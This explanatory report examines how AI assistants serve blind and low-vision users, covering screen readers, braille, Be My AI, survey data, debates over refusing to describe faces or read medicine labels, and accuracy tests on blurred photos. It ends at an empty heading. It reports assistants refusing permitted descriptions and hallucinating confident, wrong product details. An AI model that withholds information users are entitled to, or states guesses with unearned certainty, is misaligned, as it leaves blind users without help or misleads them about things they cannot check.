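# Whether AI Assistants Serve Blind and Low-Vision Users as Safely and Helpfully as Others

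## How blind and low-vision people use AI assistants

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people have no sight, or sight that glasses cannot fully correct. Many now point a phone at a soup tin, a letter or an unfamiliar hotel room and ask an AI assistant what is there. They also use assistants as everyone else does, to draft an email or look something up, and listen to the answer or read it in braille. The assistant may belong to an app for blind people, such as Be My AI, or be a general product, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. How well it serves them depends on the model, how the answer reaches the user, and what the user can do to check it.

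### Speech and braille

A screen reader is software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. Apple's is VoiceOver, which can produce both at once, according to Apple's *Accessibility Features*. Android's is TalkBack. The user moves from item to item with swipes or keys, and the software announces each heading, link, button or paragraph. Shortcuts let a practised user jump from heading to heading, but there is no equivalent of glancing down the page. OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, a promotional account of how the app of that name adopted GPT-4, identifies shopping sites as some of the most cluttered pages to get through this way. Pictures are harder still, because a screen reader on its own can't describe an image unless someone has attached alt text, a written description that the software reads out.

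Braille output requires a refreshable braille display, a device whose pins rise and fall to show text as braille. Most displays show a single line, often of 14 to 40 characters. The reader runs a finger along the line, then presses a key to show the next one. A 200-word reply, spelled out in full, fills about thirty lines on a 40-character display. Speech is faster for most people, but braille shows spelling, punctuation and digits exactly, which matters for a password or a dose. Phones have taken over some tasks from dedicated braille devices. According to the phone news site PhoneArena, Apple's Braille Access lets users take notes, open braille files and read live captions of a conversation on the display.

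The basic unit of braille is the cell, which has six dot positions in two columns of three. Each position is either raised or flat, so there are 2⁶ = 64 patterns, counting the blank. A dot at the top left is the letter a, and adding a dot just below it makes b. Sixty-four patterns are too few for every capital, small letter, digit and punctuation mark to have its own, so a cell can have several meanings, depending on the cells around it. For example, the cell for c means 3 when it follows a number sign.

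Grade 1 braille is uncontracted and spells each word letter by letter. Grade 2 is contracted: short signs stand for words and letter groups. A single cell means "the". The letter p standing alone means "people" and c standing alone means "can", so "people can" takes ten cells in Grade 1 and three in Grade 2. Anyone who converts print to Grade 2, human or machine, has to know when each contraction applies as well as the alphabet. (Braille can also travel as ordinary typed characters, one for each cell, which is how it gets into a chat window.)

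### What a model does with a photo

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Usually, software cuts the photo into a grid of small squares, and a neural network turns each square into a long list of numbers. The model converts the question's words in a similar way. It then processes both sets of numbers together and produces its answer one word, or part of a word, at a time, choosing each according to how probable it is given the photo, the question and the answer so far.

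Those probabilities come from training. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the model behind the first version of Be My AI, describes two stages. The model first learned to predict the next word in documents from a large body of text and images. OpenAI then adjusted it towards the outputs that human trainers preferred. Neither stage compares a finished sentence with the picture. If the cooking time on a packet lies just outside the frame, the right answer is that the photo does not show it, but a model can also give the time that such packets usually carry, in the same even tone. Content that the image or source does not support is called hallucination.

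The new models can hold a conversation, which older recognition software could not, so a user who gets a vague first answer can ask again. Jesper Hvirring Henriksen, the chief technology officer of Be My Eyes, told OpenAI that a basic recognition app could name a ball on the floor but could not discuss whether it was a tripping hazard.

### From volunteers to live cameras

Sighted people answered blind people's visual questions before AI did. VizWiz, a research app from 2010, let a blind person send a photo with a spoken question and get an answer from online workers. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the app was poorly suited to complicated questions because it handled only one photo and one question at a time. Video calls avoid this limit. Be My Eyes, a Danish start-up, connects a blind caller with a volunteer who looks through the caller's phone camera.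 Its chief executive, Mike Buckley, told Hadley, an organisation that teaches people with sight loss, that the founder was losing his eyesight and was frustrated at always having to ring family and friends. Aira runs a similar service with trained professionals. Software took on some of the simpler tasks. Microsoft's *Seeing AI*, a free app released for the iPhone in July 2017, reads text, describes photos and identifies products.

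In 2023 Be My Eyes added a GPT-4 feature called Be My AI to its app. OpenAI reported that the pilot began in March with nearly 200 BLV testers, and that by September 16,000 people were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Be My Eyes released the feature publicly on 25 September. Testers had found that it stated errors confidently, including a dish that was not on the menu. They had also asked for descriptions of faces, a request OpenAI weighed against concerns about privacy and bias. Be My Eyes kept its volunteers available from within the AI session, partly so that a person could check the model's output.

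Be My Eyes still has volunteers, and in April 2026 it counted ten million of them and one million users (Be My Eyes, 2026). The service has expanded from phones to Meta's camera glasses. The company is also setting up a non-profit foundation to keep advanced AI tools free, according to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*.

AI description has moved into phones' built-in screen readers. In 2024, Google gave TalkBack image descriptions from its Gemini models, including for images without alt text, and a year later it let users ask questions about an image (Google, *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more*). Apple (2026) announced comparable features for VoiceOver in May, and they arrived with iOS 27 on 15 September. LUCA (2026), a totally blind Japanese blogger, ranks them first among iOS 27's new features in *勝手に選出👑iOS 27の便利な新機能Top3*.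 LUCA can use them to ask about an image or the whole screen, and to save a description as a photo's label. LUCA also uses them to take photos, which Apple may not have intended. Because it is hard to frame a photo without sight, LUCA sweeps the camera around on video, pauses the recording, asks VoiceOver what the frame shows, and saves the best frame as a still.

With live video, users don't have to take a photo. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT's voice mode on 12 December 2024, though Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) noted that at the time of their study it still required a costly subscription and had daily limits. In July 2026, OpenAI launched a new generation of voice models, GPT-Live, without live video, which remained in the older voice modes. Google has gone further towards building a tool for blind users. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* describes a research prototype that the company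 refined with Aira's users and interpreters, and on 1 October 2026 Google released Guided Vision, a setting in its Gemini Live app. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, reports that Guided Vision describes the surroundings as the camera moves and tells the user how to aim it, for example by panning right, tilting down or stepping back. More than 1,000 of Aira's testers took part in its development.

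Small developers build on the same technology. ScribeMe, developed by a blind 20-year-old in Cairo, runs on phones and Meta glasses. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) describes how the developer's sister, who is also blind, followed a safari in Kenya through the app's running commentary on the animals, how far away they were and what they were doing.

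### Who uses AI description, and for what

The fullest figures on use come from a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), a US non-profit. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,735 US adults who completed the survey between 1 July and 15 October 2025. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or health condition, including 368 who were blind or had low vision, and 665 had none. Nineteen disability organisations helped shape the questions, and people could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language.

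The survey included only adults who already used AI at least occasionally, so it cannot measure how many BLV people use AI. Of the whole sample, 72% had at least a bachelor's degree and 84% had a job. The survey also misses people such as a retired person who lost their sight at 75 and has never owned a smartphone, who may find an AI assistant hardest to use.

Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, used the same data to examine visual description. They began with the 705 people who said they had used AI to turn pictures into text or were unsure whether they had. Removing those who skipped the later questions or whose later answers showed that they did not use such tools left 622 users. Of these, 290 were BLV (79% of all BLV respondents), 168 were sighted people with other disabilities and 164 had no disability.

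| Task | BLV users (290) | Sighted users (332) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 93% | 60% |
| Describing photos | 78% | 42% |
| Describing scenes | 78% | 44% |
| Working out object details, such as what is in a can | 76% | not reported |
| Describing videos | 39% | 40% |

Reading is the most common use for both blind and low-vision (BLV) users and sighted users. The two groups do not differ in their use of the tools for video, but they differ by more than thirty percentage points on every other task. BLV users also use the tools far more often, about half of them every day. Most of the sighted users treat description as an occasional convenience, which makes them a poor basis for comparison, because the two groups may rate the same app after using it for quite different purposes.

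BLV respondents wanted help taking the picture, such as being told which way to move the phone, while sighted respondents wanted more choice in the output, including emotion and storytelling. Guided Vision's aiming instructions, released a year after the survey closed, provide the help BLV respondents wanted. The survey therefore covers earlier tools, and satisfaction with camera handling in particular may have changed since.

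BLV people also use AI for tasks other than describing images. Silverman and colleagues found that among respondents who used it for writing and note-taking, 55% of BLV users called it extremely helpful, compared with 47% of sighted users. BLV users used voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa for a wider range of tasks, with 82% dictating messages, compared with 54% of sighted users, and 69% checking the news or weather, compared with 43%. For these tasks, the assistant often replaces a small screen and a fiddly keyboard.

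### Three meanings of equal service

Equal service for blind and low-vision users can mean at least three different things, and an assistant can provide it in one sense but not in another.

One meaning of equal service is that a blind person and a sighted person who send the same photo and question should get equally good replies. The model receives the photo and question but no information about who sent them, so this kind of equality takes almost no extra work. But replies can become shorter, more cautious or more patronising when a user mentions being blind or an app adds hidden instructions for blind users. Researchers can easily test for this by changing one detail of a request and comparing the answers. However, blind and low-vision people often send different inputs from sighted people. Their photos may be blurred or miss the label, and their text may be in braille.

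A more demanding standard is the same help with the same need. Under this standard, an assistant has to give the person the information they want, such as how long to heat a tin of soup. A correct description of the tin fails if it leaves out the heating time, or if it gives the time only in the fifth sentence, because a listener has to sit through the first four. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users long answers instead of the particular detail they needed. Xie and colleagues interviewed 14 visually impaired users, who similarly complained that the app tended to start with a general description of the scene, so they had to ask further questions to get what they wanted. Applying this standard also requires deciding whom to compare these users with. A sighted person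 who wants the heating time usually just reads the tin, and almost any assistant falls short of that, but it may do quite well if the comparison is with a sighted person using the same assistant.

The last meaning is the same risk of harm. Risk depends on how often the answers are wrong, how often the user fails to notice, and how much harm an unnoticed error does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant gets 5 answers in 100 wrong for everybody. If sighted users catch four of the five errors by looking and blind users catch two, sighted users miss one error in every 100 answers and blind users miss three. In the AFB survey, BLV users did report harm from errors more often than sighted users. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) reports that the 26 blind people interviewed tried tools out first in familiar, low-risk settings, checked answers by non-visual means, compared several apps and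 chose when to bring in a sighted person. All of that takes time, and a sighted user can often do the same job with a glance.

Helpfulness and safety can also conflict. Be My Eyes warned users from the start not to rely on Be My AI for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. Apple rules out navigation, medical diagnosis and any situation in which someone could get hurt, and Guided Vision comes with advice not to use it for navigation or obstacle detection. Users who follow these warnings run less risk, but they still have to find another way to do tasks such as reading a prescription.

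## The main views on whether the service is equal

Few people dispute that AI assistants give blind and low-vision people information that was hard to get before, but people disagree about whether this amounts to equal service. Some argue that assistants narrow the gap between blind and sighted people, while others argue that the assistants' errors harm blind users more than sighted ones. A separate disagreement concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that limit what an assistant will do. Critics say guardrails withhold information that sighted people get by looking, while defenders say they protect the people in users' images and sometimes the users themselves.

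These views are partly compatible. Hanuschock and Silverman, for example, recommend both that developers never censor a description without the user's consent and that they warn users against relying too much on AI for medical information.

### Assistants narrow the gap

*Native Speakers* (Lamb, 2026) makes the boldest case for AI as an equaliser. Phillip Lamb, a software architect who helps the American Council of the Blind with AI projects, wrote the essay with Liad Yosef, who co-created MCP Apps, a standard for apps that run inside AI assistants. Lamb and Yosef start from the fact that language models work in words, as screen-reader users already do. A screen reader gives every heading and paragraph the same weight, so the listener has to work out which ones are useful. A model can answer the question "What's on this page that matters to me?"

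Be My Eyes made a similar argument when it adopted GPT-4. Its technology chief, Henriksen, told OpenAI that the model could summarise a page of shopping results the way sighted people scan one, jumping between the important points.

On this view, blind people also gain more than sighted people from the same tool. Lamb and Yosef describe a blind man who talks through a draft with an AI on the way to work and arrives with a finished document. A sighted colleague would save some time this way, but someone who used to struggle with a word processor through a screen reader saves much more, so the gap between them narrows. Another blind person wanted an assistant to explain how to assemble a product by saying exactly where to put their hands, information a sighted person gets from the pictures on the box.

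Lamb and Yosef also compare screen-reader users with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other programs, such as a train company's website. An agent can look at the page and click, as a person would, or it can use a text description of what the site offers, such as a function that books a seat. MCP Apps supports such descriptions, as does WebMCP, a browser standard from Google and Microsoft that was in early preview when the essay appeared. Lamb and Yosef argue that screen-reader users need much the same information from software in general, because a person or agent that cannot see an interface depends on a description of what the software is and what it can do.

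In its advice on building websites for agents, Google already points developers to the accessibility tree, the structured outline of headings, buttons and fields that a browser passes to a screen reader. Companies treated accessibility as a compliance cost for decades, but they now have a commercial reason to do much of the same work. Lamb and Yosef think this will give blind people most of the access they need, but people, unlike agents, also need plain language and a manageable pace.

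The claim is most convincing for the accessibility tree. Screen readers use the tree directly, so improving it helps blind people who never use AI. Functions that only an agent can call help less, because a blind person has to reach them through an assistant, which may cost money, and then trust its account of what it did. Lamb and Yosef accept that the ordinary screen must still work with a screen reader, and they call cost the most immediate barrier. Agents can also often work from a screenshot, which gives a site's owner less reason to label the buttons.

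The National Federation of the Blind (2026), a US membership organisation, also doubts that accessibility will arrive by itself. In a July resolution, it argued that AI models write inaccessible code by default because they learn from a mostly inaccessible web. It cited the WebAIM Million report, which found detectable accessibility failures on 95.9% of the top million home pages in 2026, a share that had risen as AI-assisted coding spread. The AI boom had clearly not made the web accessible as a side effect, although the timing does not prove that AI caused the rise. The Federation still sees promise in these tools, because a blind person who has struggled for years with bad interfaces can now describe a better one and have an AI build it, if the coding tool works with a screen reader.

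The evidence on whether assistants suit blind and low-vision people who work with text covers how well replies work with a screen reader and whether models can read and write braille.

### The same mistake costs more

When an assistant summarizes a page poorly, a blind person may have no sign that anything is missing, while a sighted person can still see the rest of the page. Lamb and Yosef acknowledge this problem and call it omission, meaning that the model could have reported a relevant visual fact but did not. In their example, an AI helped a blind developer throughout but did not mention that the letters on the screen were cut off, and the developer learned this from a sighted colleague.

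Many accessibility researchers think the main inequality is that blind and low-vision users have more difficulty checking an assistant's output. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) notes that blind people often rely on a system's output alone because it is hard to verify. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that errors might also do more damage because some blind and low-vision people use AI to read medical and financial documents, which sighted people may need it for less often.

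*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a visually impaired person who asks an AI which of two almost identical boxes of medicine to take, gets a quick and certain answer, follows it, and later finds that it was wrong. The article reports on research by Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, and colleagues. Søgaard criticizes the tone of the answers as much as their accuracy. A model that sounds equally sure when it reads and when it guesses gives the user no cue to check. Søgaard also says that the risk of error is greatest in complex situations, when people most need help, and fears that assistants will make people less independent by giving them something they cannot trust.

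Other researchers argue that blind people also get more errors in the first place. *Misfitting With AI* borrows the term "misfit" from the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, who uses it for a clash between a body and its surroundings. The paper applies the idea to computer vision, which developers have mostly built for sighted people, using sighted people's data. People who cannot see the screen commonly take photos with half the label out of frame, but such photos may be unusual in the model's training data. Søgaard's team saw a similar bias in the usual tests of these models, which mostly used clear pictures that sighted people had taken and shared online.

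A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the other. Better training data might make a model as accurate on blind people's photos as on sighted people's, but an unnoticed error would still harm a blind user more. Researchers can check for a gap in accuracy by comparing results on photos taken by blind and sighted people. To learn how much harm errors do, they have to ask people or watch what users do with a wrong answer.

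In *Beyond Alt Text* (2025), Alex Katsarakes of the American Foundation for the Blind describes a slower kind of harm. Once a platform generates alt text automatically, it may stop encouraging people to write their own, and may give readers no way to flag a bad description. Katsarakes calls this "automated inclusion", because the platform looks accessible even though nobody has checked whether the descriptions are good. In one of the essay's examples, an AI caption describes people smiling at a party, but the picture shows three people in suits at a funeral. A blind reader might not realize that this caption is wrong, but would know to ask someone about the picture if it had no caption.

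The argument from checking is strongest for facts that a sighted person can confirm at a glance, such as the name on a box. It applies less when an assistant misstates a point of tax law, because good eyesight does not reveal the error and blind and sighted users are in much the same position.

### Guardrails withhold what sighted people see

An assistant can also fail a blind user by withholding information. In 2023, Be My AI stopped describing faces to some of its testers. One of them, Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, was disappointed and felt entitled to the same information as a sighted person, according to the Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*.

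Be My Eyes largely agreed in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), writing that blind people hoped for what a sighted person gets "from just looking around". Without descriptions of faces, they found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The company asked only for descriptions (a man with grey hair, smiling), not identification (his name), which it said raised much more complicated legal issues.

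This argument is strong because a refusal rule that applies to everyone withholds information only from blind users. When an assistant will not describe a face in a photo, a sighted user loses very little, because they can still see the face on the screen.

The National Federation of the Blind's *2024 Resolutions* (2024) state the principle that equal access must include equal access to visual information, because most people can see and much information is presented visually. The Federation cited a version of Be My AI that would not describe any image containing an identifiable person, even if that person was taking the picture.

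Some users go further. In the comments on AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast episode for blind users of Apple products, one person argued that blind adults should have a legal right to descriptions of anything sighted adults can look at, including pornography. Another said that using an AI for intimate pictures would be more comfortable than asking a volunteer, who would have to look at them too. A commenter who disagreed thought privacy law settled the matter, whatever blind users wanted.

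Lamb and Yosef extend the complaint to medicines. They think an assistant creates more risk by refusing to read a pill bottle than by reading it, and they blame guardrails designed for a different threat. They want AI companies to treat "this is an accessibility need" as a reason to answer.

Anyone can tell an assistant that they are blind, whether or not it is true. A commenter on AppleVis suggested that requests from Be My Eyes carry their own identifier, so that OpenAI could apply different rules to them. An identifier would be harder to fake than a sentence in a chat, but sighted people can download the app too. Paired tests, which change only the mention of blindness, can show whether assistants already make allowances for users who say they are blind.

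### Guardrails protect other people, and sometimes the user

OpenAI had legal and other reasons for limiting what its model said about people's faces. The Deccan Herald noted that Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using biometric data such as a faceprint. OpenAI also worried that the model would make judgements about someone's gender or emotional state. The model could recognise some public figures, and OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal warned that it might misidentify a person who was nearly famous.

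The legal worry reflects a moral concern that the people in the photo, unlike the user, have not chosen to use the app and may never know about it. Camera glasses make this more pressing, because a wearer can photograph a whole street without raising a phone. Senator Markey's office announced in *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology* (2026) that three US senators had written to Meta to demand details of its reported plan to add facial recognition to its glasses. The senators accepted that the feature might bring real benefits to blind people, but warned that the glasses could capture thousands of faces without consent and link them to names and workplaces.

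A month later, the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) and 74 other organisations, including groups that work against domestic violence, asked Meta to abandon the plan. They argued that nobody can get meaningful consent from everyone a wearer walks past, and that a stalker could use the glasses to identify a victim or an abuser could use them to track a child. They said opt-outs and design changes would not help because the technology itself is dangerous. They did not mention blind wearers. Their demand for no facial recognition on any Meta wearable allows no exceptions, though it is unclear whether they had considered one for blind people.

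Most of this concerns identifying people, which Be My Eyes had not asked for. In practice, a model that describes faces may also identify people. David Redmond, who wrote about the dispute for the sight-loss charity Vision Ireland, found that Be My AI had once given a person's name when asked only to describe a picture. A company that allows descriptions of faces therefore has to stop the model from adding names.

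The comparison with sight also limits what blind users can claim as equal access. A sighted person recognises friends across a room, and a blind person can reasonably ask for help to do the same. But nobody learns a stranger's name by looking. Glasses that named strangers would give a blind wearer more than equal access, and a sighted wearer the same new ability.

With medicines, the person at risk is the user. Those who favor caution argue that a confident wrong answer is worse than none, because someone who gets no answer knows they still have to find out. Søgaard told Hildebrandt that an assistive tool's ability to hold back matters at least as much as its ability to answer. There are also safer ways to read a prescription, such as ScripTalk, a device that reads labels aloud using an electronic tag on the bottle.

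But the safer way may be expensive or unavailable. In 2024, the National Federation of the Blind complained that a US health programme for veterans' families could not supply talking labels through its free mail-order pharmacy. Blind members who needed the labels had to use a retail pharmacy and pay part of the cost, which sighted members could avoid.

Distinguishing abstention from refusal resolves some of the conflict over medicines. An assistant abstains when it says that the image does not allow an answer, and refuses when it declines, on policy grounds, a request it could answer. Søgaard wants assistants to abstain when a label is blurred, while Lamb and Yosef object to assistants refusing to read a legible one. An assistant could satisfy all three by reading clear labels and asking for a better photo of blurred ones. The hard cases are labels that the model classifies as clear but misreads.

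### Compared with what?

Much of the disagreement comes from people judging assistants against different alternatives. On AppleVis in September 2023, one blind user compared Be My AI with what had existed before, thought that blind people had never had it so good, and was happy to overlook a few gaps. Another compared the same app with what sighted adults are free to look at, and felt like a child who may see only what their parents allow.

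An assistant that is usually right looks good compared with no help at all. Katsarakes concedes that a vague description can be better than no description, but calls "better than nothing" a "dangerously low bar" for accessibility.

Comparing an assistant with a human helper sets a higher standard for equal service. OpenAI invited this comparison when it promised the same context and understanding as a volunteer. A person can notice a hazard that nobody asked about, but a person who reads out a bank statement also learns what is in it. Hanuschock and Silverman found in the AFB survey that most users of description tools preferred AI to a human reader for sensitive material if the tool kept no images, but few did if the images went to a technology company. An assistant can therefore protect privacy better than a human helper but be less accurate, or the reverse.

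The last baseline is a sighted person using the same assistant. This comparison shows how much more errors and refusals burden blind and low-vision users, and it is the fairest test of whether a company serves its customers equally. It is less useful to someone trying to identify an unlabelled tin, who only needs to know whether the app is better than the other options available.

### Error rates, consequences and a single rule

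Even with an agreed baseline, error rates would not settle how cautious an assistant should be. Suppose that it can either answer a question about a label or decline. If it declines, the user has to get the information in some other way, at a cost *C* in time, money or dignity. If it answers, the user avoids that cost but faces a probability *q* of an error that they do not notice, which does harm *H*. Answering is then better, roughly, when

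*q* × *H* < *C*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the alternative to asking the assistant is an hour's trip to a pharmacy, and that one answer in a thousand contains an error the user doesn't notice. The user should want an answer if an error would be less bad than a thousand such trips. An error about the flavour of a soup clearly would be, but an error about the dose of a heart drug may not be.

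Blindness raises both sides of the inequality. It raises *q* because the user cannot check the answer by eye, and it raises *C*, the harm from declining to answer, because the user cannot look instead. People who worry about errors focus on the left-hand side, and people who object to guardrails focus on the right. Neither group can show that assistants should generally be more or less cautious with blind users, because the right level of caution depends on the task. *C* also depends on what the user does next. If someone who gets no answer picks a bottle by feel, *C* includes the risk of taking the wrong pill.

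One option is to let users decide for themselves, but they need some idea of *q* to do so. Silverman and colleagues recommend that developers tell people how accurate an assistant's outputs are. This would help most if the figures covered the user's own kind of task and photo, since a high average score is little evidence of how well the assistant handles a curved bottle in a dim bathroom.

The inequality does not account for the people in the picture, who bear a risk and get nothing in return. Redmond compares their position with that of a taxi driver who does not want a dog in the car. Society has long accepted that a blind passenger's right to travel with a guide dog outweighs the driver's objection. Redmond concludes that neither society nor the law has decided whether a blind person's right to an accurate description of a face outweighs the objections of people who do not want software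 to analyse their faces.

The comparison with guide dogs supports an exception for blind people better than it supports a feature for everyone. The law allows guide dogs without letting every passenger bring a pet, and the harms that worry the ACLU of Massachusetts come largely from giving the general public facial recognition. But a narrow exception needs some way to establish who qualifies, and asking for proof would require blind people to disclose a disability to get information that others get by looking. Passers-by also may not know that a camera is present, unlike a driver with a guide dog in the car.

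The National Federation of the Blind wants the law to allow detailed descriptions but stop companies from storing, spreading or misusing the images described. This would address much of the privacy problem with descriptions while taking little away from blind users. It would do less to protect people from being identified, because a stalker needs to hear a name only once.

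## Are photos taken by blind people described less accurately?

When a blind person's photo is clear, good models can almost always name what is in it. They make many more mistakes when the photo is blurred, badly framed or turned on its side, and people who cannot see the screen take many such photos.

### How a tin of beans becomes strawberries

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models a blind person's photo of a tin of Great Value light red kidney beans. The photo is blurred, but a sighted person can still work out what it shows. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identified the beans correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash described Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B described tomato soup, and Molmo 72B, from the Allen Institute for AI, described turkey chili.

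The problems start when the photo is taken. A sighted photographer can see in the preview if the picture is out of focus, or if a tin is upside down or half outside the frame. A blind photographer gets no warning of this unless the app provides one.

Blur spreads each point of a picture over its neighbours. Large patches of colour remain visible, but the thin strokes of small letters run together. The model then receives an image of a white cylinder with a red patch and some blue marks, with little information about which words the marks spell.

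Many tins fit that description, so what the model learned about tins in training has more influence on the answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a simplified picture of what happens. To compare beans with tomato soup:

odds of beans after the photo = odds of beans before it × how many times better the photo fits beans than soup.

In an example with made-up numbers, soup starts out four times as likely as beans because more tins of soup appear in the training data. A sharp photo showing the word "kidney" might fit beans a thousand times better than soup, making the odds 250 to 1 in favour of beans. A photo that shows only a white label and a red patch fits both about equally well, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 in favour of soup. Weak evidence tends to push a model's answers towards whatever is common in the same way, although the model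 does not do this calculation.

A model's description of a blurred photo sounds just as good as its description of a clear one, because blur doesn't affect its grammar or tone. Each word also depends on the words before it, so an early mistake can lead to more. Gemini's caption went on to describe a blue Dole logo above the words "sliced red sweet strawberries", none of which is on the tin. These invented details make the mistake more convincing because the model seems to have read the label.

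Models can answer questions about a photo even when they haven't been given one. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) tested several models by asking which of four things was visible in an image, without attaching an image. GPT-5 chose a person's arm and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a striped wall. The test used only two questions, with instructions to answer in a single phrase, so it doesn't show how often models would do this in an ordinary conversation.

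### Accuracy on clear and flawed photos

Garg and colleagues first surveyed 86 blind and low-vision adults in the United States who all used screen readers and regularly used AI to describe images. About three-quarters used it to identify products at least once a week. The error they reported most often was a description that was accurate but left out something critical. For example, one person who wanted to know the shade of a lipstick got everything on the packaging except the name of the colour. Completely made-up descriptions were the least commonly reported of the survey's five kinds of error, though people can only report errors they notice.

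The photos for the test came from VizWiz, a public dataset of photos and questions that blind people had sent to a 2010 app also called VizWiz. Danna Gurari and colleagues released the dataset in 2018, and it was the first dataset of images from visually impaired users. Researchers have since had five crowdworkers caption each photo and note its flaws.

Garg and colleagues kept the photos that contained text and that at least three of the five crowdworkers could caption. Of these 14,398 photos, 2,599 were clean and about twice as many, 5,432, had a flaw that at least four crowdworkers agreed on. The researchers then kept only photos that each showed a single packaged product and dropped any product they could not identify themselves. This left 729 clean photos and 1,130 flawed ones.

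To pass, a caption had to give the product, brand and variety, with no error that changed the meaning, so "a can of beans" would fail. Four researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written which. Automatic scoring would have been much quicker, but it mostly measures how closely the wording matches a reference caption, so it can pass a caption that names the wrong product.

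| Flaw in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
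| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

(The last row includes 87 photos with other flaws, such as poor lighting or a hand in the way.)

GPT-4.1 was accurate on about 98.5% of clear photos and 75% of flawed ones. Most of the flawed photos (59%) had more than one flaw, and on those its accuracy fell to 69.4%. A second flaw usually reduced accuracy less than the first, perhaps because the first had already hidden the easiest clues.

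In a statistical analysis of all the captions, blur cut the odds of a correct answer by 88%, bad framing by 85% and rotation by 80%. These figures look larger than those in the table because they describe odds. For example, GPT-4.1 got about 65 clear photos right for every one it got wrong, but fewer than four blurred photos right for every one wrong. Its odds of a correct answer fell by over 90%, while its accuracy fell by 20 points. Rotation should be the easiest flaw to fix because an app can turn a photo upright, whereas blur and bad framing remove information.

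Some of the mistakes fit the explanation that models fall back on what is common. Three models identified a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero in a badly framed photo as Pepsi Zero, and the fourth identified it as Dr Pepper Zero. Gemini identified a box of Select Choice granola bars as Quaker, a much better-known brand, even though its own caption mentioned the words "SELECT CHOICE" on the box.

But some captions failed because they were incomplete rather than false. Llama's caption for a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends sweets failed because it left out "Chewy" and "& Friends". The failure rates therefore combine omissions with hallucinations, which affect users differently. The prompt also included an instruction to avoid vague language, which may have made the models less likely to express uncertainty.

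The choice of photos, however, makes the models look more accurate, because Garg and colleagues removed every photo that people could not make out. An earlier analysis they cite found that only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packaging were legible.

### Is it the photo or the person?

BLV people took every photo in this test, including the 729 clear ones on which GPT-4.1 was almost always right, so the photographer's blindness did not lower accuracy by itself. A sighted person who sent the same blurred photo would get the same kind of answer, but would be more likely to notice the blur and take another photo.

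The test had no sighted photographers, so it does not measure the difference in accuracy between blind and sighted people's photos. It also did not compare clear and flawed photos of the same products, so the products in the blurred photos might have been harder to name anyway. One pair of photos comes close to such a comparison. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred photo that was rotated 90 degrees and cut off half of the "M". Three of the four identified it in a second photo that was also blurred and rotated but showed the whole "M".

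An older study, *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023), did compare photos from BLV people with images from the web. It tested 25 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text and is a component of many other systems. Each version had to pick the right name for an object from a list. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on average for the BLV users' images. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst.

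The images from blind and low-vision (BLV) people came from VizWiz, to which more than 11,000 people had contributed, and from ORBIT, a set of videos that 67 BLV people made of their own belongings. Image quality was only one cause of the lower accuracy on these images. In ORBIT's simplest videos, which show one object alone, CLIP correctly named 58.9% of ordinary objects but only 36.5% of those that only BLV people use, such as guide canes and braille note-takers. Assistive objects appeared 16 to 17 times less often than ordinary ones in the captions of three large training datasets. Training on more data raised accuracy for both kinds of object but left the gap roughly constant. Giving the model five example pictures of an object reduced the gap in some cases, which suggests that users could teach an assistant to recognise their own things.

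CLIP was also seven percentage points less accurate when a description gave an object's material ("plastic") than when it gave its colour ("yellow"). Blind people have more use for words like "plastic", which describe something they can feel.

The gap therefore comes from the photo, but blindness affects both how the photo looks and what is in it. A sighted person who photographed a braille note-taker would get the same wrong name, but few sighted people own one. Assistants provide equal service in the sense of giving the same reply to the same photo, but the models in these tests did not give blind and sighted users the same help with the same need.

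### Other objects, other languages and everyday use

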